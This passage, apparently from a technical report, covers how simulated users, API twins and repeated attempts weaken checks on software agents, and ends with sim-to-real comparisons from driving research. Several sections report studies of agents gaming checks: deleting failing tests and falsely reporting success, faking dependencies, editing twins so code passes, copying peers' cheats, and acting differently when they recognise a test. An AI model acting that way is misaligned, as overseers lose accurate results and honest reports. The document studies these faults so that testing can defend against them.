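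Zhou's and Seshadri's studies also disagree about how well GPT-4o predicts outcomes. Its ECE was 9.6 points in Zhou's study and 15.1 for the American participants in Seshadri's. Zhou's human groups differed from each other by 8.1 points, so a simulator could not be expected to do much better than 9.6 there.

The two studies used different agents and different numbers of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues also sorted tasks by average success across all simulators, an average that depends less on luck than five runs with one simulator. The size of an error doesn't show its direction, so the smaller error neither confirms nor contradicts Seshadri's finding about hard and moderate tasks.

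### Whether realistic style improves the forecast

Basing simulated users on real conversations can make them more realistic. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) created 7,275 user profiles from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Each profile has instructions such as "Frequently repeat words or phrases for emphasis" and, where possible, examples from the real person's messages.

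To test the profiles, GPT-4o recreated 600 of the conversations, and a GPT-4o judge compared each copy with the original on five features. When the simulator knew only the person's goal, the judge found a match in 6–8% of cases for each of the four features of style and manner. The simulator wrote polished, formal English regardless of how the person wrote. The fifth feature, technical knowledge, matched in 93.3% of cases, which raised the average over all five to 24.2%.

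Adding the profiles raised that average to 45.3%. Linguistic style remained the hardest feature to reproduce and matched in only 26.2% of cases, because GPT-4o struggled to write messily even when told to. The same model played the user and judged the result, so the scores may include some shared bias.

Instructing a model to show an emotion can make it a less realistic user. When τ-bench described a customer as "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was upset. With such instructions, the average length of GPT-5-mini's messages rose from 514 characters to 1,218. The same task can therefore be harder or easier depending on how dramatically the model plays the user.

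#### Agent success with real profiles

The researchers then ran τ-bench with six models simulating the user and an agent based on GPT-4.1. The table gives the average success rate, with the range across the six simulators in brackets.

| Customer's instructions | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, including emotions and manner | 48.7% (42.0–56.0%) | 61.4% (49.1–75.4%) |
| Task only | 48.3% (38.0–54.0%) | 68.4% (50.9–77.2%) |
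| Task and a real person's style | 45.1% (41.3–49.3%) | 64.9% (47.7–76.3%) |

Real styles lowered success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks compared with the task-only version, as one would expect if ordinary simulators are too easy. But no people took part in this experiment, so it can't show whether the lower rates are closer to those with real users. The existing human results can't show this either, because they come from different agents.

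If real styles made all the simulators more accurate, their forecasts should move closer together. The range of forecasts shrank from 16 points to 8 on airline tasks but grew from 26 to 29 on retail tasks. Averaging three runs for each simulator with a real style may partly explain the narrower range on airline tasks.

Some of the new failures came from the simulator's mistakes. In one airline task, the customer is supposed to demand a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. A simulated user with a hesitant style agreed to cancel at the first opportunity, so the check failed the agent for doing what the customer had asked. In another task, a terse customer didn't say which reservations to cancel, and the agent cancelled four instead of two. The second failure could happen with a real customer, and the agent should have asked which reservations the customer meant.

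#### Tests of style and outcomes together

In a small experiment that tested both, Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to correct the differences they had found, and ran 50 tasks. Some features of the simulator's behaviour became more human, but it became worse at predicting success. Its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its ECE rose from 18 to 29 points.

When Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be less polite, its calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but rose for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerian participants. The change also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level.

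*UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that examples of real messages made simulated users' wording more realistic for eleven of the twelve models tested, but did not consistently improve how the simulated users gave feedback.

The evidence therefore supports using real conversations to improve simulated users' style, but it does not show that doing so measures the agent's success more accurately. Style may still matter for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that assistants trained with more human-like simulators performed better.

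Newer simulators may soon remove much of the difference in style. On RealUserSim's fidelity test, *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a score of 94.0 for a model trained to imitate users and 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. A different judge or set-up could explain some of the increase from the original 45.3%, and the test doesn't measure how well a simulator predicts outcomes.

#### Planting faults in simulated users

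A team can test such measures by planting faults, as it would to test a harness. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users who worked with agents on products such as websites and games. Some faults made the users approve broken work, favour one agent or pursue the wrong goal. A behavioural index from Zhou and Sun's study detected none of the ten, although it was designed for customer service.

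One fault, which forced the simulated users to stop early, made them look more realistic. They normally wrote more messages than the real users had, so stopping early brought their conversations closer to the average human length. The researchers detected all ten faults with their own set of measures, but they had designed both the measures and the faults.

One study compared six simulators using 351 real sessions. The simulator that behaved most like the original users was not the best at ranking agents. A team choosing between two agents therefore needs to test whether a simulator ranks agents correctly, even if its simulated users seem convincing.

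### Customers who can lose interest

In both τ-bench studies, researchers paid people to pursue assigned goals. Zhou and Sun's team also discarded conversations that a judging model rated as poorly acted. Ordinary customers may be less patient or decide they no longer want the product, so even these human baselines may be too favourable to the agent.

Chen studied people who were free to leave, using 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen cut off a sample of the conversations at several points, gave a simulator the text up to that point and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then sorted both the real and the simulated messages into categories ranging from resisting the sale to deciding to buy.

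The simulator closely matched customers who eventually bought, but made non-buyers seem much more interested than they were. Simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% of their messages, compared with 25.1% for real ones, and considered the offer in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. Testing a sales agent on this simulator would therefore overstate how well its tactics work on non-buyers.

Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested reduced the average error to a fifth, but barely changed the difference between buyers and non-buyers. The simulator now made some genuine buyers seem less interested. It has to identify which customers will leave, not just allow for the possibility that some will.

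#### Forty shoppers and their simulated doubles

People who shop for themselves also explore in ways that a simulator may not. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, 40 people used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and a simulated double of each person was then given the same tasks. Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, described the results in an interview with Prolific, which recruited the participants. According to *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed* (Bhatia, 2026), each double received the person's demographic details, a personality test and a description of their shopping habits.

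People and doubles took a similar number of turns, and the doubles' decisions to buy or not matched people's with an F1 score of 0.9. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were right with the share of real purchases that the double predicted. If 82% of the people had bought something, though, a double that always bought would also score 0.9.

The person and their simulated double chose exactly the same product in only 1.3% of pairs. The same person might choose differently on another day, so this doesn't prove that the doubles were poor imitations. The differences in behaviour are clearer, since people clicked on the wrong things and looked at products above their budget, which the doubles never did. One participant complained that Rufus had mistaken their gender and kept recommending menswear, but none of the doubles reported frustration.

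The doubles generally praised Rufus, but people were more satisfied with the product they had chosen. Like GPT-5.1's survey answers, the simulated ratings were not higher on every question. Wang recommends using doubles to find obvious problems early and people to judge a version that is nearly ready.

### When changing the agent also changes the user

*The Illusion of Intervention*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, explains that a change in the agent or its surroundings, called a treatment, can also change what kind of person the model simulates. A comparison between two versions of an agent can therefore be misleading, even though a simulator that is too easy might help both versions equally and so distort the comparison less than it distorts an estimated success rate.

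In a trial with people, researchers assign participants to versions at random, so the groups are similar on average. A simulated user has no fixed age or experience unless the instructions specify them. The model fills in missing details from patterns in its training data, where certain situations occur more often with certain kinds of people, so changing the version can also change the kind of user it simulates. The paper calls the resulting difference between the groups user drift.

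Suppose experienced customers succeed 80% of the time with either version of an agent, and inexperienced ones 50%. Version A uses plain language, and half of its simulated customers behave as if they were experienced. Version B uses technical terms, which lead the model to play an experienced customer 70% of the time. The measured success rates are then

A: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

B: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

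Version B appears six points better, although the two versions work equally well as each other for each kind of customer. Drift in the opposite direction could hide a real improvement.

To detect drift, the paper proposes negative control outcomes, characteristics that the treatment should not affect. A team could ask the simulated customers their age or how long they have shopped online. If the answers differ between versions, the team is comparing different customers. Similar answers are weaker evidence that the customers are the same, because they may still differ in something the team did not ask about.

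The team can reduce drift by specifying more about each user, especially characteristics that affect the result. In this example, it would give both versions the same mix of experienced and inexperienced customers. In the paper, choosing relevant characteristics substantially reduced bias in both simulated surveys and conversations with agents.

Adding arbitrary details may not help. When Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated users typical names and cities from each country, the ECE fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya.

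A trial with people can test whether a simulated comparison of two versions is right. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running many tasks with simulators and a smaller set with people, covering every domain and both easy and hard tasks. If people use both versions and rank them differently from the simulator, the team should not rely on the simulated comparison, but it may be able to use the results from people to correct the simulated scores.

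## How a check weakens over time and repeated use

A measured value of *m*, the chance that a defective output passes, describes a check as it was when measured. The check can later get worse without any visible failure. One cause is environment drift, a growing difference between the environment and the real system it stands for. Drift happens when a vendor changes the real service, when a different model starts playing the simulated user, or when agents edit the environment until it matches their code. The other cause is repeated use, because the builder can try again after each rejection, often with a hint about what to change.

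### When the real service changes

Most APIs that release new versions eventually make a change likely to break programs that rely on them. In *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?* (Serbout and Pautasso, 2024), 2,148 of 3,075 web APIs (70%) had done so. By convention, a vendor announces such a change with a new major version number, for example by going from 2.4 to 3.0, but at most 517 of the APIs always followed this convention. The most widespread breaking change was removing an address to which programs send requests. This came with a new major version 246 times and with a smaller update 1,186 times, so a team that rebuilds its simulated copy of an API only for major versions would miss most of these removals. The sample comes from public code repositories and leaves out APIs that never released a new version, so large commercial services may be more careful.

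Serbout and Pautasso compared only the APIs' formal descriptions. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, also lists changes that leave an operation's description intact but alter the content of its replies, the login rules or the limits on requests.

The same request can even have opposite effects in two versions. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both accept a request that creates a code repository and specifies only its name, but version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. Software that passes on a simulated twin of version 1.4 could therefore publish the code of a customer who still runs version 1.3.

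Tools made for agents change especially fast. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested hosted MCP servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. They also found, from the version histories of 515 servers, that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. By comparison, the 17 practitioners interviewed for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) made planned breaking changes only every three to six months, although bug fixes and migrations could force earlier ones.

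Benchmarks that use live websites can become outdated as the sites change. *WebCanvas* (2024) re-examined 780 older web tasks and found that 96 had expired, even though it had already excluded tasks that mentioned dates. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that 47% of the tasks it re-examined were impossible or had outdated reference solutions. In *WebFovea* (2026), the reference answers to 13 of 100 tasks no longer matched the live site or used a different definition, and another 16 tasks needed sites that the researchers couldn't reach. When a reference answer is outdated, the check wrongly rejects an agent that reports what the site shows today.

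#### How long a twin stays correct

Suppose a twin imitates 40 endpoints (the separate operations of an API), and each endpoint changes once in two years on average in a way that makes the twin wrong. If the changes come at random and independently of each other, the chance that all *k* endpoints still match after *t* days is

P(all match) = exp(−*kt* / 730)

For 40 endpoints and 30 days, this is exp(−1.64), or 19%.

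| Days since the twin last matched | All 40 endpoints still match | Average number that no longer match | Five given endpoints all still match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 99% |
| 7 | 68% | 0.4 | 95% |
| 30 | 19% | 1.6 | 81% |
| 90 | 0.7% | 4.6 | 54% |

The last column applies to a scenario that uses only five endpoints. After 30 days, the twin as a whole is probably out of date, but about four in five such scenarios still run on correct endpoints.

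Real changes are rarely independent, because vendors tend to change several endpoints in one release. If the same number of changes came four at a time, 66% of 30-day periods would have none, but each release would make four of the simulation's endpoints wrong at once.

### When a different model plays the user

When a team switches its simulated user to a newer model, the score of an unchanged agent can shift substantially. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a test of four agents on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark with the simulated phone company, in which three models took turns playing the customer. The agent GLM-4.5-Air completed 57.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Switching between these two models would have led a team that required 75% to accept an agent it had previously rejected.

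With Sonnet 5 as the simulated customer, scores were highest in all twelve combinations of agent and subject area. The agents' ranking changed less than their scores, and in the phone-company tasks it was the same with all three simulated customers. Comparing two agents on one simulator is therefore safer than comparing this month's score with last year's.

A team can't avoid the problem by keeping its old simulator forever, because providers withdraw models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench study, but its provider had retired it.

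The score can also stay the same while the test becomes easier. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks, with seven models playing the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the customer model. Jain and Sandhu also used a model to check whether each simulated customer followed its instructions. By that check, the customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it.

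On the phone-company tasks, the agent scored 0.947 whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini simulated the customer. But Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in only 47.4% of runs, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. A team that replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Sonnet 4.6 would see no change in the score, even though the agent would less often have to find out what the customer knows. Each task ran only once with each simulator, so small differences between simulators may be due to chance.

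### When agents edit the environment

When code fails on a twin, either the code or the twin may be wrong, and an agent with permission to change both can make the code pass by changing either one. In the earlier example, the builder assumes that a payment service returns dollars when it returns cents. A correct twin exposes the mistake. If the builder then changes the twin to return dollars, its code will pass, and so will any other program that makes the same mistake.

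There is no good measurement of how often agents alter twins in this way, but they do similar things elsewhere. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to install software projects and made up missing components so the installation would pass its check. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it, and some broke a rule they had just quoted. The samples were small.

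In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions contained a severe misrepresentation of success. One agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the tests. The 2% includes every kind of severe misrepresentation, so the share of sessions in which an agent weakened a test is probably smaller.

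People loosen checks too. WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, is no longer maintained by its creators, so each company that uses it decides which tasks to repair. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one company removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were merely difficult. Another changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe into a search for one with at least 4.5 stars, which is easier to find. Even careful repairs make results harder to compare. *Back to Basics* (2026) moved the dates in 64 tasks forward by three years and removed outdated tasks, and it warns that its scores aren't comparable with scores on the full sets.

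### Countermeasures against drift

#### Contract tests

A contract test is a list of requests with conditions that each reply must meet, such as which fields it contains and what type of value each holds. The team sends the requests to both the twin and the live service. If the twin passes and the live service fails, the service has probably changed.

A contract test misses anything its conditions don't mention, especially a value that changes while its format stays the same. It also misses changes that affect only unusual inputs. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this with tasks based on documented changes to Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. In one case, Python's sum function had become more accurate, so its results no longer matched the totals stored in a company's ledger.

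For each task, the researchers assembled every possible repair from a set of prepared code fragments and ran the wrong ones through a check. The check accepted 41% of the wrong repairs when it used typical inputs. Adding one input per task, written from the release note that announced the change, reduced that to 6.5%, and the check still rejected only 1% of the correct repairs.

The extra input helped less when a stronger model wrote whole programs. GPT-5.6-luna produced few wrong programs, but of the wrong ones that ran without an error, the check accepted 71% with typical inputs and 48% with the extra one. Writing a test from each release note takes little effort and is worthwhile, but it can't help with changes the vendor doesn't announce.

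#### Recorded traffic

A team can also save real exchanges with the service and use them again later:

1. The team records requests and replies from the live service, with the date.
2. A program removes values that differ every time, such as timestamps.
3. The harness sends the recorded requests to the twin. Any difference in the replies means that the twin doesn't behave as the service did on that date.
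4. The harness sends the same requests to the live service. Any difference means that the service has changed since the recording.

A team that leaves out the last step may find that its twin and its recordings agree perfectly because both are equally old.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers for eleven weeks. Seven tools began to reply differently despite fixed version numbers, three of them after a reinstall of the same version.

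This method can't detect a change that never shows up in a reply, such as a tool that secretly sends data elsewhere. It also misses changes in parts of a tool that the recorded requests don't reach, which is why two altered tools passed every time in one test. Some requests are also unsafe to repeat on a live service. For example, resending a recorded refund would pay the customer twice. The team then needs a test account, which may have different limits from a customer's.

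Without such a check, the damage may stay hidden. In another *ProbeID* experiment, altered tools affected 15 of an agent's 16 tasks. When the agent verified the tools first, they affected nine. The agent's success rate was the same in both cases.

#### Scheduled comparison with the live service

A team can regularly repeat StrongDM's comparison of each twin with the live service. Whenever the two differ, the team repairs the twin and reruns the scenarios that use the affected operation.

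In the example with 40 endpoints, a twin that the team compares and repairs every day is completely correct 97% of the time on average. This falls to 83% if the team does this weekly and to 49% if it does so every 30 days.

These figures assume that each comparison covers every endpoint. If the team never compares four of the 40, the chance that all four still match after a year is 14%, no matter how often it compares the other 36. Endpoints that charge money or delete data are the easiest to leave out, and errors in them may do the most harm.

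#### Version records and restricted editing

If a comparison with the live service shows that a twin has been wrong for some time, the team needs to know which passes depended on it. The harness should therefore save the following with every verdict: the versions of the twin and the scenarios, the names of the models that played the user and the judge, and the date of the last comparison. Before replacing a simulator, the team can run the old and new ones on the same outputs to see how much the scores change.

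*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) sets out a policy of this kind for a web benchmark. Its maintainers will regularly check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand, publish every change as a new version, and keep the old ones. *WebFovea* suggests storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, which would show later whether the answer was ever right.

To stop agents from fitting the environment to the code, the team can deny the builder write access and require a reply from the live service as evidence for every change to a twin. The sample instructions in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* forbid agents to loosen tests, or to delete failing tests without an explicit order. File permissions are safer than instructions, given how the agents in the installation experiment treated their rules.

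Version records can't show that a service still behaves as it did, as the seven tools with fixed version numbers demonstrate. Restricting edits to the twin also makes its existing errors harder to correct.

### What repeated attempts do to a pass

Even a check that never drifts becomes less reliable if the builder can keep trying. If each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* wrong attempts passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For ten attempts, that is about 40%.

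This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. That is reasonable if the builder writes a different program each time, or if simulated users and judging models make the verdict vary. It is not reasonable when the same program is resubmitted to a coded twin with fixed assertions, because the verdict will be the same every time.

Giving the builder feedback weakens a check further. If a failure report shows that a balance was $10 when it should have been $50, the builder can correct the calculation or write a special case for that customer, and either change will pass the check. The builder also learns more from each report about what the check examines, so a later wrong attempt is more likely to pass than an earlier one.

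In the following example, the builder can solve 800 of 1,000 tasks and always gets the other 200 wrong. The check rejects 5% of sound outputs, and the builder stops as soon as an attempt passes.

| Attempts allowed | Sound outputs that pass | Defective outputs that pass | Defective share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 760 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Ten, each wrong attempt with a 5% chance | 800 | 80 | 9.1% |
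| Ten, with the chance rising by 3 points each time | 800 | 176 | 18% |

A team that measured *m* on single attempts would expect the share in the first row but might get the share in the last row. It should therefore count how many attempts each pass took and measure *m* on the outputs of the whole loop.

Requiring several passes in a row helps if a wrong program sometimes passes by luck. If the program passes 5% of the time, its chance of passing three times in a row is about one in 8,000. Requiring more passes does not help when the check always misses the defect.

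#### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores on visible tests can diverge from software quality. Coding agents built 30 large programs, from a simple file reader to an operating system kernel. They could run visible tests, each covering one feature, as often as their budget allowed. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test does both in one query.

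All the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was about 43–48 percentage points whichever search strategy it used. Large gaps were more common in larger programs, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size.

The gap remained throughout the search, and in several settings the worst cases became worse as the agents made more attempts. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply memorised the test inputs.

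Most of the gap isn't necessarily deliberate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of gaming. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* are also harder, because features that work separately may fail together. But an honest failure and a trick have the same effect on someone relying on the pass. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's best models may do better than the ones tested in early 2026.

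### Why hidden scenarios wear out

StrongDM gets less protection from hiding its scenarios each time somebody uses the results to make a decision, even if the builder never reads a scenario.

Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a program, each of which would satisfy users 80% of the time, and tests them all on the same 100 hidden scenarios. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If they vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the team will select a version that scores about 87%. On fresh scenarios or with real users, that version would score about 80%.

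A check weakens faster if the builder learns more than the score. A list of failed scenarios shows where to make changes, and an error message may reveal the expected result. Results can also reach the builder through people, for example when a developer reads a failed scenario and adds a sentence about it to the builder's instructions.

When many agents share their work, one agent's trick can spread to the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

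Catching a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents still cheated. In experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. Agents also carried the habit over to new tasks with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

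A software factory that stores old attempts for its agents to learn from should therefore remove the ones that gamed a check, including those the check caught. To keep its scenarios from weakening quickly, a team can return only a pass or a fail, limit the number of runs, regularly write new scenarios, and reserve some for rare, important decisions only. If a program scores 87% on the old scenarios and 80% on new ones of the same difficulty, the seven-point difference estimates how much the old scenarios have weakened.

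### How often agents game their checks

Reward hacking means meeting a measure of success without doing the intended task. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a known risk of reinforcement learning, which trains by rewarding results and so can reward unintended ways of getting them.

Cheating rates differ widely between current models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and notes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates.

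Gray Swan counts harmful shortcuts as well as score tampering. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. A check that measures only free space would pass this run.

Rates of cheating also depend heavily on the task. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 models from four companies exploited shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. A low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios is a good reason to prefer a model, but a team can't use it to predict how often that model will game the team's own check.

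#### The effect on scores

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, calculated how much cheating raised the scores of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts solved the task honestly, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. If those passes count as false, *m* was about 0.21.

Explicit instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. With the strictest wording, eight models still got some of their passes by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to.

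Gray Swan reports the share of runs that involved cheating. A team deciding how far to trust a pass needs the share of passes that involved cheating, which can be higher. *Countdown-Code* measures gaming only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that failed every test would otherwise appear honest.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable safeguard. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The models didn't consistently admit this when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The measured cheating rates are lower limits because the model that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat more often.

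AISI reviewers read the records of its runs by hand before it publishes scores, which takes time but protects the results from any cheating they notice. A language model can do part of this work. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a model that reviewed the agents' work was very good at recognising clear cases of gaming, and hidden tests added little. Hidden tests are still useful for finding software that fails for ordinary reasons, as it often did in *SpecBench*.

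### Agents that recognise a simulation

If the output under test is an agent, it may notice that its surroundings are artificial and act differently than it would with real customers. MIRI's report gives a March 2026 example in which Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then found the answers. Its scores in those runs measured its ability to identify the test instead of the ability the test was meant to measure.

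If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the check underestimates how often it breaks rules. Suppose it breaks a rule in 2% of the runs where it recognises the simulation and in 10% of the rest. If it recognises 30% of the test runs, the check measures a rate of 7.6%, and if it recognises 90%, the check measures 2.8%. The rate with real customers would be 10% in both cases. The error therefore grows as models get better at recognising simulations, even if their behaviour towards customers stays the same. If an agent instead breaks more rules when it believes nothing is real, the check would overestimate the rate.

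One way to look for this effect is to sort runs by what the model writes in its reasoning. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* did this with Claude Opus 4, separating runs in which the model stated that it was in an evaluation from those in which it stated that it was in real use. But this method can miss runs in which the model recognises a simulation without writing this down. Similarly, AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

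Small signs, such as the identical portfolio figures in Voroshilov's sandbox, can reveal that an environment is a twin. Ordinary code does not detect these signs, but a builder that knows the twin's address can write code that behaves differently there. A check that runs only on the twin would never detect the difference.

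## Comparing simulated verdicts with real outcomes

A team can find out how far to trust a simulated pass by running the same output in the simulation and in real use, then comparing the results. This reveals errors from any source, including faulty replicas, unrealistic simulated users and agents that behave differently during a test. Such comparisons seem rare for software agents, apart from the studies that replaced simulated users with people.

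Researchers in driving and robotics have compared simulated and physical tests for years. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one.

### A model car and its digital twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compares a one-sixteenth-scale electric car with its digital twin. A neural network steers the car around an 11-metre track using camera images. The researchers built the virtual track from a photograph of the real one and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real camera's. They tested three network designs, all of which could drive 50 laps on either track without leaving it.

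To make the networks fail, the researchers altered the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five strengths. They also used adversarial images, which contain a small pattern calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. Each of the 321 tests consisted of one simulated lap and one real lap.

| Change to the camera image | Tests | Passed in simulation | Passed on the real track |
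|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Compression and lower resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 4 | 14 |

Pass rates across the 285 corruption tests were close, at 31% in simulation and 28% on the real track. But the simulation overestimated performance under blur and brightness changes and underestimated it under some of the other changes. It also underestimated performance against adversarial patterns, perhaps because they work better on clean artificial images than on noisy real ones.

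Stocco and colleagues also scored each failure by how early the car left the track and whether it recovered. The simulated and real scores were the same in 58% of the corruption tests and 56% of the adversarial ones. The simulated and real pass-or-fail results matched in roughly 85% of the corruption tests.

In a separate analysis, the real car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 corruption tests that the simulated car passed. The real car failed 206 corruption tests overall (72%), so the simulation missed only about 12% of the real failures (*m*). The share of false passes was much higher than *m* because the real car failed so often.

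Some of the disagreement in these figures may come from the networks rather than from the simulator, because Stocco and colleagues trained a separate network for each setting, one on virtual images and one on real images. A team comparing a twin with a live service should run the same version of its software on both.

#### Why a realistic appearance is not enough

In ordinary driving, the steering angles in the simulation were statistically indistinguishable from those on the real track, but the car's position in the lane differed significantly. The real car drove less smoothly, with sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest this is because real images are noisier and the car's mechanical parts take time to respond to a command.

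Each steering command changes the next camera image, so small differences can add up over a lap. A simulator can look right in every image and still give the wrong verdict, like the replica that confirmed a refund without changing the balance.

Replacing one simulated part at a time helps to find the cause of a wrong verdict. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested a small car and its simulated twin in four set-ups: pure simulation, real driving, and two that combined real and virtual parts. It measured the gap between simulation and reality separately for the car's movements, perception and overall behaviour. A software team could do something similar by replacing one simulated service at a time with the live one. If the verdict changes consistently, the simulated service just replaced is the likely cause.

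### Verdicts that change between runs

A simulator can also give different verdicts on the same test. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each test ten times in five set-ups and counted it as flaky if it passed in some runs and failed in others. Most set-ups had four requirements, such as staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance from other cars. The table gives the share of flaky tests for the requirement that had the most flaky tests.

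| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA with a simple controller | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA with Pylot, which combines several neural networks | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA with Transfuser, a single neural network | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG with its own driving system, in traffic | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG with its own driving system, on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driving system, so a simulator that gives consistent verdicts on simple tests may not do so on complicated ones.

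Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 tests whose results varied between runs. They saw something physically impossible in only one, where the streets disappeared beneath the car. In many others, the car behaved plausibly in every run but hit another vehicle in some, so watching a single run would not have revealed a problem.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* traces such variation to physics calculations, image rendering, and processes that run at the same time.

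Simpler simulators may be more consistent. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of its test scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA, but none were in MetaDrive, which simulates the world in less detail. A consistent simulator can still be wrong in the same way every time, as a faulty coded replica can.

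Random variation also limits how often simulated and real verdicts can agree. Suppose a scenario passes 80% of the time both in simulation and in reality. One simulated run and one real run will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even though the simulator is perfect. A team should therefore repeat some of its live runs to see how often they agree with each other.

### What agreement between simulators can show

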